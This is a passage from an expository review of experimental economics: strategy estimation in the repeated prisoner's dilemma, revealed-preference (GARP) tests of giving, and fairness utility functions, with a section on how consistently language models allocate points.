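Dvorak (2020), in *stratEst*, describes a free software package that can shorten the list automatically. It fits the full list, then refits it with each strategy left out in turn, and drops a strategy if doing so improves a chosen criterion. It repeats this until no further removal helps. Two of the criteria, where d is the number of estimated parameters and N the number of recorded moves, are

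AIC = −2 ln L + 2d

BIC = −2 ln L + d · ln N

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. With 1,000 recorded moves, adding a strategy that requires estimating only one more share improves AIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, and improves BIC if it raises it by more than about 3.5. A third criterion, ICL, adds a further penalty if the model doesn't clearly identify which players use which strategy.

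These criteria favour a short list, so some players may still use a strategy that was left out. If every record is unbroken cooperation, dropping either tit-for-tat or grim trigger doesn't lower the likelihood as long as the other stays. The criteria also only compare models with one another, so they can't show that a whole list fits badly. Dvorak's package has a separate test for that, which compares the number of times players made each move with the number the fitted model predicts.

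### Shares close to zero

Both experiments used the bootstrap to estimate standard errors. The analyst resamples the players with replacement, estimates the shares again, and repeats this many times. The standard error of each share is the standard deviation of its estimates across the resamples.

This method understates the uncertainty for strategies that no one in the sample seems to use. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's most cooperative treatment, Always Defect has an estimated share of zero and a standard error of zero, because resampling players who don't use a strategy can't produce one who does. But there were only about 44 players per treatment. If 5% of the population used Always Defect, a sample of 44 would contain none of them about one time in ten.

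A Bayesian version gives a more sensible answer here. Bland's chapter re-estimates the 2011 data with a prior that treats all possible combinations of shares as equally likely. If the analyst could classify every player with certainty, this would be the same as adding one imaginary player for each of the six strategies. A strategy that none of the 44 real players used would then get a share of 1/50, or 2%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Bland reports almost exactly these values for win-stay-lose-shift and T2 in the first treatment. With samples this small, the choice of prior also matters for large shares, which this one pulls down. Always Defect falls from 92% to 83% in the same treatment.

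### One tremble rate or several

The basic method gives everyone the same error rate ε, although some people are surely more careful than others. Each additional move that matches a strategy multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 if ε is 0.05 but only 4 if ε is 0.2. Suppose a player who makes errors 20% of the time matches tit-for-tat on two more moves than Always Cooperate. If the two strategies are equally common, the odds in favour of tit-for-tat should be 16 to 1. But if the rest of the group is careful and the common estimate of ε is 0.05, the formula gives 361 to 1.

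*Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2020) extends the method to let tremble rates vary between players. Bland compared 60 versions of the model and selected one with six strategies, in which the distribution of tremble rates also differs between strategies.

Letting tremble rates vary seems to make little difference to the estimated shares. In the textbook chapter, Bland re-estimated the 2011 data with tremble rates that vary between players but follow the same distribution for every strategy, and no share moved by more than four percentage points. Fudenberg and colleagues found that their shares barely changed when each strategy had its own rate. The change probably matters more for classifying individual players, because the odds for a single player are so sensitive to the tremble rate ε.

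Even when tremble rates vary, a tremble is equally likely whether the player loses a little or a lot by it. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) uses a different mixture model for this reason. Its types are preferences instead of strategies. The larger an option's advantage in utility, the more likely a player is to choose it, and the model also includes trembles.

Dvorak's package lets the analyst choose a single tremble rate, a separate rate for each strategy, or a separate rate for each state of the automaton. Anwar and Georgalos used the package, with one rate per treatment, to estimate how people play against a chatbot. The package can also estimate a strategy's cooperation probabilities from the data, so an analyst can include semi-grim without fixing those probabilities in advance.

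Another option is to let the probability of using each strategy depend on a player's characteristics, such as age or answers to a questionnaire. Dvorak warns against first assigning each player to the most likely strategy and then running a regression on those assignments, because when the assignments are uncertain, the regression underestimates the effects of the characteristics.

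## Does strategy estimation recover the strategies people really use?

Moves alone can't show whether an estimated strategy is the one a player had in mind. Some experimenters therefore use strategy elicitation, in which players write down a strategy that is later used to play for them. The experimenter can then estimate strategies from the players' moves and compare them with what the players wrote.

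### Players who write down a plan

Dal Bó and Fréchette did this with 372 people in *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2019). They reused the payoffs from their 2011 experiment, with R at 32 or 48.

Each session had three phases. People first played in the usual way for about 20 minutes. They then wrote a plan by answering five questions about what to choose in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For another 20 minutes they still chose every move themselves. Between supergames they could revise the plan, and they saw what it would have done in the last one. When the time was up, even in the middle of a supergame, the plan began making their choices. This third phase lasted about 15 supergames, and they could no longer revise the plan. Every point earned money in all three phases, so a careless plan could reduce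 their earnings.

The table shows, in percent, the last plans of the 246 people who had only the five questions. The other 126 could also pick from a menu of named strategies, some with longer memories. Suspicious tit-for-tat opens with a defection and then copies the partner.

| | Always Defect | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Always Cooperate | Other plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
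| δ = 1/2, R = 32 | 70 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| δ = 1/2, R = 48 | 36 | 5 | 36 | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| δ = 3/4, R = 32 | 50 | 18 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| δ = 3/4, R = 48 | 11 | 0 | 39 | 33 | 9 | 9 |
| δ = 9/10, R = 32 | 22 | 10 | 12 | 42 | 6 | 8 |

The Always Defect column includes plans that would cooperate only after histories they can never reach, and the Always Cooperate column includes plans that would defect only after such histories.

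Dal Bó and Fréchette then applied strategy frequency estimation to the players' moves. The next table covers a narrower sample in which every stated strategy was among the five candidates, so the test favours the method.

| | Most common stated strategy | Stated share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1/2, R = 32 | Always Defect | 73% | 76% |
| δ = 1/2, R = 48 | Grim trigger | 42% | 48% |
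| δ = 3/4, R = 32 | Always Defect | 59% | 48% |
| δ = 3/4, R = 48 | Grim trigger | 41% | 56% |
| δ = 9/10, R = 32 | Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% |

The method identified the most common strategy in all five treatments, but it was worse at distinguishing between cooperative strategies. With δ = 3/4 and R = 48, 36% of players had stated tit-for-tat as their strategy, but the method estimated 13% and overestimated the shares playing grim trigger and Always Cooperate. Because people cooperated in 77% of rounds in the second phase of that treatment, few histories contained the defections needed to tell these three strategies apart.

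### When a strategy is missing from the list

Dal Bó and Fréchette also left suspicious tit-for-tat off the list of candidate strategies. In one treatment, the estimated share of players using Always Defect then rose to 96%, although only 53% had stated that strategy. Other stated strategies were also missing from the list, so omitting suspicious tit-for-tat explains only part of the gap.

The model classifies players who use suspicious tit-for-tat as Always Defect because the two strategies rarely make different moves when cooperation is rare. With δ = 1/2 and R = 32, people cooperated in about 9% of first rounds in the second phase, and half of all supergames end after one round. A player using suspicious tit-for-tat would therefore deviate from Always Defect in the second round of only about 4% of supergames, and the model can treat those few moves as trembles.

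The 2011 estimates in the previous section don't seem to exaggerate the share of Always Defect, even though the list of strategies behind them also lacked suspicious tit-for-tat. Backhaus and Breitmoser reproduce later estimates from the same data that include suspicious tit-for-tat, and the share of Always Defect in these is within four percentage points of the 2011 estimate in every treatment.

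### Players who can randomise

Plans made of fixed moves can't show whether people randomise. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) gave players five sliders, one for each entry of a memory-one vector. Each slider set the chance of cooperating to a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, so players could choose from 101⁵ (about 10.5 billion) strategies.

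All 124 participants had passed a quiz on the instructions, which 34 others failed. They played 60 supergames with δ = 0.95. In the first ten, they chose their own moves. In the next ten, they had a strategy they could revise or override. The strategy then played two blocks of 20 for them, and they could revise it only between the blocks.

In the last block, 67% of the strategies randomised after at least one history. Another 30% were exactly Always Defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and about a third of the strategies that randomised were close to one of those three. Among the clearly random strategies, the largest group was a mixed form of tit-for-tat. Its most typical member cooperated with probability 1 in the first round, 0.95 after CC, 0.25 after CD, 0.6 after DC and 0.1 after DD (the player's own move comes first).

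Nobody built semi-grim, which cooperates with the same probability after CD and DC. Even when Romero and Rosokha allowed each probability to be off by 25 percentage points, only 10 of the 124 strategies matched semi-grim without also matching grim trigger.

They then ignored the sliders and estimated strategies from the moves. When the candidates were the 20 pure strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues had used, the three most common were again tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Always Defect. Many of the people who had built the mixed form of tit-for-tat seemed to be classified as playing the pure form. With another published list, which included semi-grim, semi-grim was the most common strategy, at an estimated 35%.

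Romero and Rosokha attribute this to two features of the model. It ignores the first round, so semi-grim can describe players who open with either move. Semi-grim also fits nearly everyone after CC and DD, which preceded about 80% of the moves, and it has a free parameter that can be adjusted to fit the other moves. The players whose moves it fitted best included one who had built grim trigger exactly, one whose strategy was close to tit-for-tat, and one whose strategy was close to Always Defect.

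A calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a player uses the typical mixed tit-for-tat above and makes 100 moves: 30 after CC, 10 after CD, 10 after DC and 50 after DD, as in the experiment. Suppose also that the player cooperates exactly as often as expected, which is 2.5 times after CD and 6 times after DC. Semi-grim, with a cooperation probability of 0.425 after both CD and DC and an 8% tremble rate elsewhere, gives these moves a likelihood about 12 times as high as tit-for-tat with a 13% tremble rate does. An analyst with only these two candidates would choose semi-grim, even though the player is more than twice as likely to cooperate after DC as after CD.

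Adding a mixed tit-for-tat with one free parameter would help, but after a hundred moves its likelihood would be only about three times that of semi-grim, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart with confidence.

The amount of randomising also depended on the design. Only 2 of a slider's 101 settings involve no randomness, so someone who clicked without much thought would almost always randomise. Romero and Rosokha ran further sessions in which players first chose whether a rule should be random at all, and could base it on up to eight earlier rounds. The share of mixed strategies fell to between 53% and 55%, not a significant drop, but the randomness in the moves those strategies actually made fell by half.

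Players in the main sessions also moved towards pure strategies. Between the two blocks, 48 players made their strategy less random and 24 made it more random. Pure strategies generally earned more.

### The case for semi-grim

The opposing case begins with average behaviour. In the working paper *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (2013; published in a journal in 2015), Breitmoser re-analysed four experiments with 748 people and about 37,000 decisions. Across 18 treatments, people cooperated with a probability of roughly 0.9 after CC, 0.3 after CD, 0.3 after DC and 0.1 after DD. If the probabilities after CD and DC are equal, a player who has just been exploited is as likely to cooperate as one who has just exploited the partner, whereas tit-for-tat requires the exploited player to defect and the exploiter to cooperate.

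Breitmoser also had a theoretical reason to expect semi-grim. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo had found in 2011 that cooperation becomes common once δ passes

δ* = (T + P − S − R) / (T − S)

With the payoffs from the first section (12, 7, 4 and 0), δ* is 0.75, while grim trigger is already an equilibrium at 0.625. Breitmoser proved that δ* is also where an equilibrium in semi-grim strategies appears. In this equilibrium, both moves have the same expected payoff after every history, so players are willing to randomise. Breitmoser estimated that about half of players used such strategies when δ was near δ*, and nearly all did when it was well above.

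The theory only partly fits the data. Average behaviour was semi-grim even in treatments where no semi-grim equilibrium exists. The equilibrium that Breitmoser selects also predicts that cooperation after both players cooperate will fall as δ rises, but in the data it increases.

The evidence that the two middle probabilities are equal is also weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. In regressions that allow for differences between individuals, Breitmoser could reject equality in only 4 of 17 treatments. But the estimated probability was higher after DC than after CD in 16 of the 17, which would be very unlikely if the two were equal. The pattern was weaker when Breitmoser averaged players' own rates instead, with DC higher in 10 of the 16 treatments with enough data.

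Averages can also mislead because some players reach a given history more often than others. Suppose 45% of players use tit-for-tat, 45% Always Defect and 10% Always Cooperate, and each supergame lasts ten rounds. Against an Always Defect player, a tit-for-tat player faces CD once and then defects, while an Always Cooperate player faces it nine times and cooperates each time. Two thirds of all moves after CD would then be cooperative, even though 90% of players would always defect there.

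Backhaus and Breitmoser studied this problem using the 12 experiments described earlier. Few players' cooperation rates after CD differed clearly from one half, which is evidence against a population made up of unconditional cooperators and people who always punish. Backhaus and Breitmoser also compared models of the whole population, and deliberately favored the pure strategies in the comparison.

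For each of the 32 treatments, they tried 27 models built from pure strategies. Some models let players open with either move, and some let players switch strategies between supergames. They kept the best model for each treatment, which amounts to choosing among 27³² (about 10⁴⁶) combinations, and did not penalize the result for this search. The table compares these best models with three simpler models on a version of the ICL criterion, where lower is better.

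| | First halves of sessions | Second halves |
|---|---|---|
| Best pure-strategy model for each treatment | 24,919 | 22,070 |
| Always Defect and semi-grim fixed at 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 24,205 | 21,739 |
| Always Defect and semi-grim with estimated probabilities | 24,201 | 20,545 |
| Always Defect and two unrestricted memory-one strategies | 24,202 | 20,410 |

The fixed version does significantly better than the pure strategies in the first halves and about equally well in the second halves. The two flexible models clearly do better in both.

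Backhaus and Breitmoser conclude that players are defectors, strong cooperators or cautious cooperators. The two cooperative types differ only in the first round, when strong cooperators cooperate more than 90% of the time in most treatments, and cautious ones between 20% and 50% of the time. As δ rises relative to δ*, cooperators replace defectors, and strong cooperators then come to outnumber cautious ones.

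This is good evidence that fixed rules with trembles leave something out, but weaker evidence that semi-grim is what's missing. The unrestricted strategies in the last row could have taken the form of mixed tit-for-tat, and they fit no better overall than semi-grim. But each model gives everyone of a type the same probabilities, whereas the strategies people built in Romero and Rosokha's experiment varied a great deal.

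Backhaus and Breitmoser respond to the 35% result by arguing that many of Romero and Rosokha's players used strategies missing from the list, so the model was bound to misclassify them. They also tested their own method on simulated players who used pure strategies with trembles, in shares that Dal Bó and Fréchette had estimated for 17 treatments. With 50 players and 20 moves each after the first round, the method wrongly chose semi-grim in 1.6% of runs.

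That result shows that the method rarely mistakes pure strategies for semi-grim, but not how it would classify players like those in Romero and Rosokha's experiment, who mostly randomised and tended to cooperate more after DC than after CD. A simulation based on the strategies those players built would be a better test.

### Does writing a strategy down change it?

Backhaus and Breitmoser also question whether a written strategy is the right standard. People writing a plan may prefer simple strategies because the payoffs are easier to work out. Committing to a strategy for many supergames also spreads risk.

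They give the example of a ticket that pays 10 dollars or nothing with equal probability. A mildly risk-averse person might refuse to pay 4 dollars for one ticket but value a bundle of 20 at 99.35 dollars, almost 5 dollars each. Similarly, a player might commit to a risky strategy for 20 supergames but act more cautiously when choosing one move at a time.

Behaviour changed in Romero and Rosokha's experiment, mostly after CD. When people chose each move themselves, they cooperated after 35% of CD rounds. This rate fell to 27% once they had a strategy they could still override, and to 17% and 12% in the two committed blocks. Part of the fall came before anyone had committed to 20 supergames, so spreading risk can't be the whole explanation.

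Romero and Rosokha suggest that incentives, more careful thought and learning could all have contributed. Learning alone seems an unlikely explanation, because in the 12 ordinary experiments cooperation after CD rose from 30% in the first half of sessions to 33% in the second.

Dal Bó and Fréchette checked for the same problem by comparing play with and without elicitation, using their 2011 data as well. Of 24 estimated effects, two were significant at the 10% level, about what chance would produce. However, the estimates for play after CD had standard errors of 6 to 15 percentage points, so in some treatments they could have missed a fall as large as the one in Romero and Rosokha's experiment.

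### What would settle the dispute

Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to avoid choosing candidate strategies altogether. They used the same 12 experiments and described each player by five cooperation rates, one for each entry of a memory-one vector. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the players into five groups whose members were as similar as possible.

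About 30% of players nearly always defected, and 5% nearly always cooperated. Another 25% resembled tit-for-tat, 20% suspicious tit-for-tat and 20% grim trigger. The groups also departed from the pure strategies in regular ways. For instance, players resembling tit-for-tat sometimes repeated their own last move instead of copying their partner's. Heller and Tubul report that their groups predict play better than the pure strategies or semi-grim.

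Backhaus and Breitmoser object that k-means treats a rate based on four moves as if it were exact. They simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, and k-means always split them into at least three groups, with heads rates of about 15%, 50% and 85%. They also argue that, apart from the defectors, Heller and Tubul's groups lie closer to semi-grim than to any pure strategy. So to some extent the two sides are giving different names to similar behaviour.

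The studies agree that play depends mostly on the previous round, that roughly three players in ten almost always defect, and that the rest mostly cooperate after both players cooperated and defect after both defected. They also agree that pure strategies without errors don't describe the data well, and that most people who could write down a random strategy did so. They disagree mainly about whether individual cooperators respond the same way when only they defected as when only the other player did, and whether they would still randomise after more practice.

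The most direct test would compare the same person's moves after CD and after DC in ordinary play. For a single player, telling a probability of 0.25 from one of 0.6 takes about 30 observations of each outcome. In the 12 experiments, only 448 of more than 1,900 people faced CD at least five times in the second half of a session. Longer sessions would provide more observations, and so would partners who sometimes defect by accident, but Fudenberg and colleagues found that such accidents make people more lenient.

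A second experiment could test the objection to elicitation. Players would write a strategy for 20 supergames. Some would be paid their total earnings, and others only their earnings from one supergame drawn at random, which removes most of the chance to spread risk. If only the first group became less cooperative after CD, the payment method would explain the change. If both groups did, the more likely cause would be having to think the strategy through.

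## Are choices about giving consistent with any stable preference?

Measuring what players care about makes sense only if they have stable preferences. Economists can test this before they choose a model of fairness. They usually use dictator games, because the recipient makes no move and the dictator's beliefs about the other player therefore hardly matter.

Consistency can only be tested across several choices, so experimenters offer many and vary the price of giving. Suppose a token is worth 1 point to the dictator if kept and 3 points to the recipient if passed. The dictator then gives up a third of a point for each point the recipient gets. If a token is instead worth 3 points kept and 1 point passed, the dictator gives up 3 points for each point the recipient gets. Each decision is like shopping on a budget where the two goods are the dictator's own payoff and the recipient's.

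### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose a dictator has 12 tokens to spend in each of two decisions. In the first, the prices are (1, 2), meaning that a point for the dictator costs 1 token and a point for the recipient costs 2. The dictator picks (2, 5), keeping 2 points and giving 5. In the second, the prices are (2, 1), and the dictator picks (5, 2). Each bundle costs 12 tokens at the prices in its own decision.

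At prices (1, 2), the dictator spent 12 tokens on (2, 5) when (5, 2) would have cost only 9. At prices (2, 1), the dictator spent 12 tokens on (5, 2) when (2, 5) would have cost only 9. Someone with a fixed ranking of the bundles, who prefers at least one of the two payoffs to be larger, would not make both choices.

Very different people can avoid such contradictions:

| | Choice at prices (1, 2) | Choice at prices (2, 1) |
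|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 12, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Equalises payoffs | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Maximises the total | 12, 0 | 0, 12 |
| Contradictory | 2, 5 | 5, 2 |

Economists say that a person who chooses bundle A when B was affordable directly reveals a preference for A over B. If the person also reveals a preference for B over C, these choices form a chain that reveals a preference for A over C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that a person who reveals a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, never chooses B when A costs strictly less than the budget.

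Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly what utility maximisation requires. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem in its modern form. A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function exists that every one of the choices maximises. To find such a function, one looks for a utility level u and a positive number λ (roughly, the value of an extra token) for each choice, so that for every pair of choices s and t

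u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t · (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

For the contradictory dictator, both cost differences are 9 − 12 = −3, so the two inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

If choices pass the test, at least one suitable utility function explains them, but others may too. The selfish dictator in the table could instead value each of the recipient's points at 40% of one of their own. Even at prices (2, 1), a token buys either half a point for the dictator, worth 0.5, or one point for the recipient, worth 0.4 to the dictator, so the dictator keeps everything.

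The test also can't detect envy. Andrews notes that if the choices fit any utility function that doesn't leave the person indifferent to everything nearby, they also fit an increasing one. On budget lines where one player's gain is the other's loss, an envious person keeps everything and looks selfish.

### How bad is a contradiction?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a tiny slip counts the same as a complete reversal. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures the size of the violation. It multiplies every budget by a fraction e when working out which other bundles the person could have afforded, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, (5, 2) and (2, 5) stop being affordable alternatives once the budgets shrink below 9 tokens, so the index is 9/12 = 0.75. Someone aiming for equal payoffs who picked (3.9, 4.05) and then (4.05, 3.9) would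 also violate GARP, but would score 0.99.

Many researchers treat an index of 0.95 as good enough, although that threshold doesn't come from the theory. The index reflects only the worst contradiction, so one bad choice among fifty can determine the score. It can also equal 1 when the choices violate GARP, if a rejected bundle lay exactly on the budget line.

### What people do

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave eight such budgets to 142 economics students and eleven to another 34 students. The price of giving a point ranged from a third of a point to three points in the eight-budget sessions, and from a quarter of a point to four points in the eleven-budget session. The experimenters drew one decision at random and paid it out.

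The students responded to the price of giving. With 40 tokens to divide, they passed 12.8 on average when each token was worth three times as much to the recipient as to themselves, and 8.0 when it was worth a third as much. Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, and for 14 of them an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation. Three students scored below 0.95.

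This is impressive only if inconsistent people would have failed the test. In 1987, Bronars proposed checking this by simulating people who pick a random point on each budget line and counting how many violate GARP. The two budget lines in the example above cross at (4, 4), so a dictator violates GARP only by keeping fewer than 4 points at prices (1, 2) and giving fewer than 4 at prices (2, 1). A random chooser has a one in three chance of doing each, so only one random chooser in nine would fail.

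The test is harder to pass with more budgets. In the working paper *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2005), Fisman, Kariv and Markovits had 76 Berkeley undergraduates choose points on 50 randomly drawn budget lines on a computer screen.

| | Random choosers who violate GARP | People who violate GARP |
|---|---|---|
| Two budgets (the example) | 11% | |
| Andreoni and Miller, eight budgets | 78% | 13 of 142 (9%) |
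| Andreoni and Miller, eleven budgets | 95% | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| Fisman and colleagues, 50 budgets | 100% | 68 of 76 (89%) |

The Berkeley students made 50 decisions, which gave them far more chances to make an inconsistent choice, so the 89% doesn't mean they were less consistent. The efficiency index is more informative. Of the 76 students, 54 scored above 0.90, compared with only 12 of 25,000 random choosers, whose average across the whole group was 0.60. Fisman and colleagues found that random choosers average 0.91 when they face only eight random budgets, so high scores in short experiments are weaker evidence of consistency.

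All eight Berkeley students with no violations kept everything every time, which is an easy rule to follow perfectly. Passing half the tokens whatever they are worth is also easy, and it gives a perfect score even though the dictator ignores prices, because it maximises the product of the two payoffs. Bronars' check rules out random clicking, but it can't distinguish weighing two payoffs from following a simple rule.

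### Selfish, equalising and total-maximising givers

Andreoni and Miller found that 43% of their students fitted one of three utility functions exactly. They assigned the rest to whichever of the three was closest.

| | Exact fit | Closest fit | Share of all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 40 | 43 | 47% |
| Equalises payoffs | 25 | 28.5 | 30% |
| Maximises the total | 11 | 28.5 | 22% |

(One student was equally close to two types and counts as half in each.)

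The selfish share is 23% or 47%, depending on whether it includes people who gave a little. Even the number of exact fits depends on the prices offered. In the eight-budget sessions, giving a point never cost less than a third of a point, so anyone who valued the recipient's points at less than a third of their own would have looked perfectly selfish.

In the Berkeley experiment, 20 of the 76 students were perfectly selfish, but only two equalised payoffs almost exactly and two maximised the total. Differences in design may explain part of the contrast with Andreoni and Miller's results. In every one of their budgets, a whole number of tokens produced exactly equal payoffs, whereas the Berkeley students had to find the point of equality on an unmarked line.

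Fisman and colleagues then excluded students who scored below 0.80 or kept nearly everything, and fitted a utility function (explained in the next section) to each of the remaining 45. When giving became more expensive, 24 spent a smaller share of their budget on it, which favours a higher total payoff. Another 16 spent a larger share, which keeps the payoffs closer together, and five hardly changed the share. The published version (2007) adds budgets with three people, so that a dictator's willingness to give can be measured separately from how the dictator weighs the other two people's payoffs.

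To look for envy, Andreoni and Miller needed budget lines that slope upwards. They fixed how many tokens each player would get and let 34 students choose what a token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens whose partner had 130 could keep the value at 10 cents, which gave the student $1 and the partner $13, or cut it to 6 cents, which gave them $0.60 and $7.80 respectively. Eight of the 34 cut the value at least once, mostly when they were behind. The choices of four of those eight were still consistent with a stable preference, though that preference had to include a dislike of some unequal outcomes.

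### Consistent choices and unknown motives

In their review *Altruism in Experiments* (2007), Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund conclude that altruistic choices appear to follow the same regularities as choices among private goods. But this consistency doesn't show why people give. A dictator who chooses (4, 4) on both budgets in the example may care about whoever has less, think people should split equally, or want to look fair to the experimenter. All three motives lead to equal payoffs at every price, so adding more budgets would not distinguish them.

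Changing who can see the gift might separate concern for the recipient from a wish to look good. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave away 23% of the money when each point they gave up was worth one point to the recipient. Andreoni and Miller cite two double-blind studies, in which even the experimenter couldn't link a gift to the giver, and average giving was 9% and 15%. That suggests that some people give partly to look good, although the studies differed in other ways too. Such a person's choices could be perfectly consistent within each setting, but less generous when nobody can tell who gave.

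### Language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first test of this kind on a language model, GPT-3.5. In one of the test's four parts, the model divided 100 points between itself and another player on each of 25 budgets, and the researchers ran this part 100 times. The model satisfied GARP in 81 of the 100 runs and averaged 0.997 on the index, compared with 0.967 for people given the same task. Of the simulated random choosers, 99.9% failed.

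The result depended heavily on wording. The original instructions gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the budgets stayed the same, but the average score fell to 0.698. The model tended to buy slightly more of whichever payoff was more expensive, like the contradictory dictator above. Offering 11 options instead of a free choice lowered the score to 0.871. These changes also made people less consistent in some tasks, but the effect was smaller.

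Chen and colleagues also checked whether the model bought less of a payoff when its price rose. A model that always gave away half its points would also pass that check perfectly, since the same number of points buys less at a higher price. However, the utility function they fitted implies that GPT-3.5 moved points towards whichever payoff was cheaper.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with four later models. The table shows average scores for dividing points with another player. In comparable experiments, people average between 0.860 and 0.967.

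| | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The two larger models were consistent in every format, and the two smaller ones were not. When the questions came one at a time, each model could see its earlier answers, which may have helped it stick to a rule.

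A model can choose consistently within one conversation without having a preference that is stable across conversations. Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to act as, say, a woman or a mathematician had no significant effect on its consistency. But in a separate set of games, including the dictator game, such personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 36% of comparisons. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the task) significantly affects how models divide money, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that inducing sadness made reasoning models give more. Personas may affect consistency too. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of these tests vary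 with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

Andrews also points out that dividing points between two payoffs on a few budgets is an easy test. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) used a harder one. In each of 161 rounds, 39 models chose among 100 combinations of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. The available combinations changed between rounds, as the options within a budget change with prices. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers, and about two would have been by chance alone. The limited menus may have forced some inconsistent choices, because a model's preferred answer often wasn't available. Seror also cautions that consistent answers don't show moral understanding.

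*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested other kinds of consistency, using financial portfolios instead of gifts. Twelve models chose between portfolios by answering with a single letter. All twelve favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were almost free of cycles. But when both options were the same portfolio, nine of the models put more than 95% of the probability, on average, on one of the two letters. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed the odds between the original two in every model. A model can therefore rank options consistently while the strength of its preference depends on how the options are presented and what else is offered.

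Abels and colleagues tested whether preferences measured with allocation tasks predict how language models play games in which other players also act. They gave the models 15 tasks of this general kind and had them play three social dilemmas, including a public goods game. Preferences estimated from the tasks did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas, but behavioural models fitted to one dilemma had some predictive value for the others.

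## How are concerns for fairness and for others turned into numbers?

Several utility functions may explain the same consistent choices. To measure how much a dictator cares about fairness, economists pick a simple function with a few unknown parameters and estimate the values that best explain the dictator's choices. They call this structural estimation. The estimates depend on which function they pick as well as on the person.

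### The main utility functions

Most researchers start from the model of inequity aversion that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two players, with x for the player's own payoff and y for the other's,

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

A player who is behind loses α units of utility for each point of the gap, and a player who is ahead loses β. Economists often call α envy and β guilt. With α = 0.75 and β = 0.4, a player who gets 10 points while the other gets 14 has a utility of 10 − 0.75 × 4 = 7. If the payoffs are swapped, the player's utility is 14 − 0.4 × 4 = 12.4. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. A player with β above 1 would throw money away just to reduce their lead.

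In 2002 Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed a function that puts a weight directly on the other player's payoff:

U = (1 − ρ) · x + ρ · y when ahead

U = (1 − σ) · x + σ · y when behind

(Their full version adds a term for reciprocity, which the next section covers.)

The Fehr-Schmidt function can be rearranged into the same form. When the player is ahead, it equals (1 − β)x + βy, so ρ is β. When the player is behind, it equals (1 + α)x − αy, so σ is −α. With two players, then, the Fehr-Schmidt model is a special case of the Charness-Rabin model, with no reciprocity and no positive σ. The two models differ in larger groups, where Fehr and Schmidt average the gaps between a player and each of the others, while Charness and Rabin add a concern for the lowest payoff in the group and for the total.

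| | Weight when behind (σ) | Weight when ahead (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Averse to inequality | negative | positive |
| Altruistic | positive | positive |
| Maximises the total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spiteful | negative | negative |

A player with a positive weight w will give up at most w/(1 − w) points to raise the other's payoff by one point. At w = 0.25, this limit is a third of a point.

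In the main alternative, which Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published in 2000, players care about their own payoff and about how far their share of the total is from an equal share. Suppose three players receive 5, 10 and 15. The middle player has a third of the total, so in this model the inequality doesn't bother that player. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the same player envies the one with 15 and feels guilty towards the one with 5.

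### Numbers from a switching point

The simplest way to estimate α is to find the lowest offer that a responder accepts in the ultimatum game. Suppose a responder accepts 30% of the pie but nothing less. Accepting leaves the proposer with 70%, so it is worth 0.3 − 0.4α to the responder, while rejecting is worth 0. If the responder is indifferent, α = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. In general, a lowest acceptable share s implies α = s/(1 − 2s). This rises steeply near an even split, from 0.75 at 30% to 2 at 40% and 4.5 at 45%, so a small change in the lowest accepted share can change the estimate a lot.

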